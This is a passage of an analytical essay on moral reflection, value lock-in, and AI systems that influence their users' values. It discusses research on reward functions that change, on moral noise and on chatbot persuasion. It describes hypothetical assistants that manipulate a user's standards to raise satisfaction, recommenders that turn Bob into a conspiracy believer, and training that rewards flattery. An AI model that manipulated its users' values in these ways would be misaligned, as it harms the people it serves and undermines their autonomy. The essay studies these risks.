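A long reflection would be more useful if people ended up agreeing and acted on their conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't count on either. Their reasons overlap with the doubts about whether idealised selves would converge, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree after reflection.

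People with different values agree on health and wealth because these are useful for nearly everything. Once everyone has plenty of both, the agreement may end. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support building hospitals today. Given enough power, the first might aim for constant pleasure with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a waste.

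Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If outside pressure can change what people sincerely believe, some of today's agreement may disappear along with the pressure.

Above all, people have done very little reflecting so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. If two walkers' paths differ by an angle $\theta$, then after each has gone a distance $d$ they are

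$$2d\sin(\theta/2)$$

apart. With an angle of ten degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. Real walkers might turn towards each other if they could see the same landmark, as moral realists hope. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the moral truth may be so strange that people who discovered it wouldn't want to act on it.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the others, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1% as good as it could be. Arguments like this one have helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

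Trade can go wrong as well. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. Trade also helps only those who have something to offer or an advocate who does. Still, if trade is our best hope, a long reflection should be designed to leave enough bargaining power to people who still disagree, rather than to end in one verdict for everybody.

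### Who would govern the reflection, and what waiting would cost

If society paused to reflect on its values, someone would have to stop people from settling matters before everyone else had finished thinking. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson worries more about our culture drifting without enough competition, so he sees this remedy as part of the danger.

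His objection is stronger if lock-in escape velocity is possible, meaning that a temporary lock-in could last long enough to secure its own extension. A council given fifty years to protect the reflection could use them to secure another hundred, perhaps sincerely believing that humanity wasn't ready to decide. An expiry date of the kind Jefferson wanted would help only if somebody outside the council could enforce it. Dividing the council's powers among rivals would make a takeover harder, but the rivals might start competing again.

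How much is lost by waiting depends on what is delayed. Paul Christiano, the researcher who defended preferences about value change against Goetz, guesses that each year's delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. If he is right, waiting ten thousand years would reduce it by a hundred-thousandth, and if the wait led to even a slightly better decision, the gain would outweigh that loss.

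But waiting could harm people alive now in other ways. About 60 million people die every year, and if a general halt to technology delayed a cure for ageing, a better future for the galaxy couldn't compensate those who died without it. A period of reflection that allowed medical research would avoid much of this harm. Waiting also favours some moral views over others. Humans kill some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. If this is wrong, a society that continues it for a century while suspending judgement does wrong throughout that time. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for decisions that nobody could reverse, and much weaker for practices that people could stop now and resume later.

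### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano would like to *decouple* deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of people's deliberation doesn't depend on the competition around them. He uses *deliberation* to mean thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements, and *competition* to mean activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever views and habits help them win, which may not be the ones they would choose. His proposal is meant to let people reflect without first stopping all their rivalries.

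Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who also want to work out what they value. They could agree to stop competing until they have finished, but each would then have to give up even economic growth that might bring an advantage later. They could compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of struggle would change them both. Christiano's alternative relies on AI systems that do what their owners want. Each system earns money for its owner and protects them, while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to think. They then tell their systems how to use what the systems have gained.

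If the systems had aims of their own, competition would instead determine which aims prevailed, and human deliberation would hardly matter. Even with faithful systems, the plan has a gap, because talking is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs Bob's arguments and experience to think well, but Bob also has a motive to mislead her, play on her fears, and make himself cleverer as fast as he can to do this better. If they avoid each other, they lose what they could have learned, and one may come back hostile. They could agree on rules against manipulation, but they would have to decide what counts as manipulation when each has a stake in the answer. Christiano admits he has no clean solution.

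They also bargain while they compete. At the start, neither knows who will end up richer, so both have reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. By the time they have thought it over, Alice may own nearly everything and see no need for an agreement. This is the reciprocity argument applied to rivals instead of generations, and it suggests they should settle a few basic terms early, even if they leave their deeper disagreements for later.

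Christiano's other worry is that decoupling would remove the competitive pressure to think and act sensibly. He imagines one person who never bothers to think about how to use her resources, a community whose bad habits of reasoning lead it to absurd conclusions, and someone so careless that he eventually drives himself mad. Ordinarily, they would gradually lose influence to more sensible people. Under perfect decoupling they would keep it, and might use it for projects that nobody really likes. Christiano still favours decoupling on balance, but he would keep some safer forms of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live.

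### Whether good deliberation needs rivals

Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had influenced the proposal, thought this worry might point to a much deeper problem, that very few people may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He argued that our present standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread mostly through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or get richer. Without such pressure, standards may drift like clothing fashions, because people hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. Another commenter asked why anyone would keep arguing carefully once AI systems had taken over the pursuit of money and status, since people often argue well to impress others.

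Dai guessed that we would lose more than half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Christiano thought half of that loss would come from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and that competition might prevent half of those failures. On his figures, giving up the discipline of competition altogether would lose about 5% of the future's potential value.

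They also disagreed about the evidence. Dai pointed to people he knew who had come to believe wild political conspiracy theories, and to policy debates in which a speaker's race or sex affected how much weight people gave to the argument. Christiano didn't think these episodes showed that societies tend to decline permanently, and noted that threats of violence and insecure property often contribute when societies go backwards. Neither has a test case, because no society has yet been both rich and free from rivals for long. Dai's account of the Enlightenment doesn't fully support him. Conquest may explain how its standards spread, but not why people found them convincing, and armies have spread bad ideas too. Christiano is more worried that someone will make a bad idea permanent before they can recover from it, so he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

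### A future that nobody chose

If nobody separates competition from deliberation, competition alone could take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future* in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were often worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

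He thinks that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- *A world government* could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
- *Strong coordination* could let separate states do the same by agreement. On a small scale, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey avoided overfishing by drawing lots for places and rotating them, with no outside authority to enforce it.
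- *A strong advantage for defence* could let a society ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Let $G$, $M$ and $D$ stand for these conditions. If an evolutionary future is certain when all of them are absent, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G,\ \text{no } M).$$

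For example, chances of 60%, 70% and 50% give a lower bound of 21%. For the bound to fall to 5%, three equal chances would each have to be about 37%. Someone who is 95% confident that humanity will choose its future must therefore be fairly optimistic about at least one of the conditions. Assadi doesn't offer figures of his own, and the true probability could be higher than the bound, since a world government might exist and still choose nothing.

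However, all three conditions could also help to lock values in. Forethought lists global concentration of power and lasting advantages for defence among the developments that could make one group's values permanent, and suggests that AGI could enforce treaties indefinitely. A world government that could have saved the hunter-gatherers could also have kept everyone hunting and gathering for ever. Trying to avoid a future that nobody chose can therefore make it more likely that a few people choose for everyone else. Assadi accepts that trying to prevent an evolutionary future might fail or create serious risks of its own.

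### Whether competition could leave us with values we recognise

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks an evolutionary future could contain much that we care about. In a December 2025 talk, he addressed the fear that competition among huge numbers of AI systems would strip away every value except the drive to grow. He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight yet remain enormously varied. When one species does very well, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, so no single type takes over.

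Human values came from competition. Groups whose members help each other can defeat groups whose members act alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty, along with anger at cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and duty. Millidge argues that if this happened to us, something like it could happen among AI systems.

It would happen only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with each other, ways to communicate, and memories of who cheated. A simple model shows why power and memory matter. Suppose that two traders each get 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. After any cheating, neither is ever honest again. If $\delta$ is the chance that they will deal with each other again after each round, honesty pays when

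$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

But if one trader is so powerful that he still gets 3 in every later round, whatever the other does, he gains by cheating for any $\delta$ below 1.

Millidge admits that AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some might become far stronger than the rest. The systems might merge instead of trading, or read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible and the values that guard against it were no longer useful. They might also calculate the best moment to betray each other in every case, whereas humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't.

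His argument is a good reply to the claim that competition must destroy all value. But competition can produce values that we recognise and still would not endorse. The competition that produced friendship also produced slave-owning societies whose free citizens were loyal to each other. Cooperation based on advantage extends only to those who can return a favour or punish a wrong, which excludes chickens. AI systems might deal fairly with each other because it benefits them, and still have no reason to treat people fairly.

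## AI systems that change the values they are meant to serve

An AI system that tries to please people may change what pleases them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, calming her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than continually encouraging better habits, so the assistant calms her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but when she first asked for help, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

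The assistant changed Alice's standards without anyone telling it to, because its success was measured by her satisfaction and her standards were easier to change than her diet. The company that offered to make Fernando delighted with his pension knew what it was selling, but the assistant's developers may not know that their system has this effect.

### A reward that can change

Engineers often describe a decision problem by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and a *reward function* that scores every step. The system then looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, consists of

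$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person might be in, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that she would give, in cognitive state $\theta$, to an action $a$ that takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. Finally, $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world. (A change in $\theta$ need not be a change in values, since she may only have learned something or become hungry.)

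In their main example, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a believer or remains one. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his original outlook. He scores each action as follows:

| | Leaving him alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob scores every step, including those at which he would have the other outlook. The original Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the designer has to decide which Bob's scores to use at each step.

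### Initial, current and final preferences

Suppose the system makes three choices and Bob starts with his original outlook. The designer could add up the scores Bob would give those choices based on his outlook at the start ($R_{\theta_0}$), at the time of each choice ($R_{\theta_t}$), or at the end ($R_{\theta_H}$, where $H$ is the number of choices).

| Preferences used | Total for leaving him alone | Total for always showing him the theories |
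|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

Using his current preferences invites manipulation. The original Bob hates the first video, which costs 100 points, but the believer enjoys the second and third. Over $H$ steps, turning him into a believer pays when

$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H,$$

which is true from the third step onwards. Using his final preferences is worse, because the original Bob's objection never counts. Even if the system makes only one choice, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

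Using Bob's initial preferences protects him in this case, but it could also cause value lock-in for a single person. If Bob had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would have kept him one, and if he then lost his belief by chance, it would convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

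A system that serves someone's initial preferences can even have a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, but a system that serves his original ambition should keep encouraging him, overriding the new preferences it brought about.

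Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that try to maximize clicks over time use current preferences, because users click on what appeals to them at that moment. Chatbot training is usually closer to using final preferences. Raters compare a model's answers after reading them, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. Raters may prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information from them. The match is only approximate, though, and a confident answer that misleads a rater changes a belief but not necessarily a value.

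### The same numbers with a happier ending

Diana is tired and lying on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

These are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would side with the original Bob against the believer, and with the energised Diana against the tired one. But any rule that considers only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Serving initial preferences would save Bob and leave Diana on the couch, while serving current or final preferences would get Diana moving and make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Kovařík's model of value systems had the same limitation, since it couldn't distinguish the abolition of slavery from brainwashing.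 (Some people would leave Diana alone as well, on the ground that she is entitled to an evening off.)

Bob's scores also leave out what he thinks about coming to believe the theories, since he rates only being shown them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change from one reward function to another. Bob might then object strongly to being converted by a stream of videos, but not to changing his mind after checking the evidence. Diana might welcome the way a nudge changes her.

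This would bring preferences about value change into the model, and it would distinguish Bob from Diana if they felt differently about their changes. But the converted Bob would also score his conversion, and he would probably see it as an awakening and score it highly. The designer would still have to choose between his score and the original Bob's.

### Ways to avoid choosing

One way to avoid the choice is to make the system consider only the next step. A system that uses Bob's current preferences and looks one step ahead has no incentive to convert him. But it may still manipulate him if the benefit is immediate. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site its readers' trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead will take that loss into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons. Looking further ahead therefore discourages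 some kinds of manipulation and encourages others.

A designer could instead use the preferences Bob would have had without the system, which may come to differ from the ones he started with. But the system then can't help him develop better preferences than he would have reached alone, as a tutor or therapist is meant to. The system could also still push Derek into poetry. Another option is to treat one cognitive state as the authority, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but people will dispute which state to choose.

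Carroll and colleagues' own proposal lets every possible self object. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by the scores of self $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another. Such a system can influence a person only if all her possible selves would be at least as well off by their own standards.

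The original Bob vetoes the videos and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge, so in both cases the system does nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. The more selves a person could become, the more likely one of them is to object to any given action, and some of them may be people she would hate to become. It is also often unclear what doing nothing means, as with a search engine, which has to put some result first.

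### Whether a changed answer is a changed value

All these objectives rely on the system detecting when someone's preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 pairs each over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

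Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues argue that this isn't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often when a choice was difficult for them or when they weighed more features. But noise would produce much of the same pattern. In the model they use to measure difficulty, someone who gives patient A a score $d$ points higher than patient B chooses A with probability

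$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If $d$ is 3, she chooses A 95% of the time. If $d$ is 0.5, she chooses A only 62% of the time, although the weight she gives each feature never changes. So people who are nearly indifferent between two options will often answer differently when asked again, even if their values haven't changed.

A second measure comes closer to value change. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to a person's 60 answers to estimate how much each feature mattered to her. They then checked how often her models from different sessions made the same prediction. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of −0.12. They also divided participants at the median on each measure. On both measures, 147 people fell in the steadier half and 153 in the less steady half. Dividing people at the median always labels about half of them unstable,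 so these numbers don't show how common instability is. The 153 less steady people kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. An AI model trained on their answers made more mistakes, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher in one comparison, and its predictions mostly got worse over time.

People who gave steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. They may also have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use choices alone to distinguish these explanations, and need to ask people for their reasons.

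The repeated pairs can partly test whether a change in someone's answers is lasting or just noise. Suppose someone has a settled view but departs from it at random 10% of the time. Any two of her answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%, whether she gives them an hour or a week apart. If her answers differ much more often when they are a week apart, something more lasting has changed. Kiley and Vaisey used similar reasoning to look for lasting change over four years. But the test can't show whether her new view is wiser or lazier than the old one, and two weeks, though long enough to find noise, is probably too short for much moral growth.

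### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent influence, which they consider natural and unavoidable. Under their proposal, a system may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if the resulting trajectory meets five conditions:

- *Inner coherence.* The total conflict among her wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement.* She isn't too dissatisfied with the trajectory when she looks back on it with her final preferences.
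- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences don't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The system isn't expected to increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The condition of reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, because the endorsement is retrospective and Bob, once converted, is delighted with the change. Epistemic integrity protects him better, because the conspiracy theories are presumably false. But a system could make someone vain or obedient without telling her anything untrue, and her protection would then depend largely on the condition of bounded influence.

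To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with her expected preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If $\Delta(t)$ is the distance between the two at time $t$, they require that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t.$$

Over a long enough period, the first limit rules out any lasting change from the baseline, even one the person is grateful for, because the budget $B$ is fixed. Suppose talking to an AI system makes a man more patient with his children, and his patience settles five points above the baseline on some scale. He then uses up five points of the budget every week, so a budget of 500 is gone after 100 weeks.

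Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but their definition limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any one time. A designer could instead limit how much that distance grows at each step. This would permit the man's improvement, but it would also let a patient manipulator work in small steps, as with the pills offered to Gandhi in Alexander's example.

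### Who would set the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the budget, the tolerances and the way of measuring preferences, so someone has to choose them. They also describe their five conditions as only one possible set. The baseline matters most. It might be life with minimal intervention, but they suggest that an educational system could be compared with a human tutor. A devout family and a secular one would choose different tutors, so a system that one family considered neutral would count as a strong influence by the other's baseline. Kanwal and Tran also think a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence, which means somebody has to decide which paths are bad enough to interrupt.

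The company that makes an AI system is a poor choice to set limits on how the system changes its users, since it may earn more if they come to depend on it. Users have a better claim to set those limits for themselves. But if a user can raise her limit at any time, a system that has already changed her may also have changed the limit she wants. She could agree in advance to reconsider it only after a month without the system, which would work like a Schelling fence. This would protect her from sudden influence, though less so from changes that last longer than a month. It wouldn't help with children, or with changes that spread from users to everyone around them, for which a society would need common rules.

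### What better information leaves open

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system could partly solve these problems by serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This would correct mistakes like that of Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the wrong box. But they argue that it doesn't settle what to do when people's values really change, whether through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience.

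A well-informed woman starts going to church for companionship and, ten years later, cares more about prayer than about her career. She hasn't discovered any fact that her younger self lacked, and neither self is confused. Full information therefore doesn't determine which self an AI system should serve. Averaging over her past, present and future selves doesn't determine it either, because someone has to choose the weights. Tan and colleagues add that averaging treats her as a collection of moments and overlooks the unity of her life.

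They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a *good assistant* instead of with its user's preferences. A good assistant admits its uncertainty about what she values and helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It doesn't manipulate her values, but leaves them free to change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift. It would tell the churchgoer when the services are and answer her doubts honestly, without trying to hurry her faith along or bring her back to her career. If she started giving different answers about kidney patients, it could ask her why.

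Tan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so the ratings are evidence about the standard a chatbot should meet in its role.

This is more practical than searching for the one self who has authority, because we already expect different kinds of influence from different roles. A teacher may try to make a child love books, but a librarian who tried to change an adult's convictions would be overstepping. The proposal still needs an account of manipulation, and Tan and colleagues rely on work like Ammann's for that. AI systems can also change the standards that govern them. People who grow up with flattering assistants may come to think a good assistant should flatter them. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate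 the standards, and these people would bring that expectation with them.

### Influence on many people at once

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society, with changing reward functions that represent its members' combined preferences. Existing evidence that digital systems affect large populations mostly concerns moods and opinions. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people, which changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts, but only by about one word in a thousand. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

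Chatbots can have larger effects because they answer each person's own arguments. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and most people would welcome it. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who trained a model only to persuade could therefore violate epistemic integrity without intending to deceive anyone.

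Both studies measured beliefs or opinions on particular issues. The long-running surveys found that adults' values change very little, so persuading someone about a policy may not change the values behind their opinion. If chatbots do change values, the effect should be largest among people who are still forming theirs.

AI systems could also stop a society's values from changing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI models and their users form a loop. Models learn people's views from what they write, repeat those views to other people, and then learn from what those people write. Suppose that 60% of people hold a view, and that in each round a tenth of the population adopts whatever a model tells them. If the model always gives the majority view, the share who hold it becomes

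$$p' = 0.9\,p + 0.1,$$

which raises it from 60% to 86% in ten rounds, although nobody has offered a new argument. If the model instead gave each view as often as people hold it, the share would stay at 60%. The loop reduces diversity only if something in it favours views that are already common.

Qiu and colleagues supported their hypothesis with simulations and records of real ChatGPT conversations, in which the diversity of ideas fell after the release of new versions. The simulations show that such a loop could entrench beliefs, but their results depend on how the simulated people learn and whom they trust. The diversity of ideas in the real conversations may have fallen because different people were using ChatGPT after each release, or because the same people were using it for different tasks. The fall also doesn't show that users' values have become more alike, let alone that later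 models learned from those chats and passed the narrower range of ideas on.

Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied. Each writer might be pleased with the help while readers lose some variety. The same could happen with values if each person gets sensible advice but society ends up with fewer dissenters.

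If an AI system changed the values of most of a society, the change would be difficult to measure. Researchers can estimate how a system affects individual users by comparing them with similar people who don't use it. But in this case, people who never used the system would still have parents, teachers and friends who did, and could adopt the changed values from them. The comparison would then underestimate the system's effect, and might show no difference if everyone's values had changed together.
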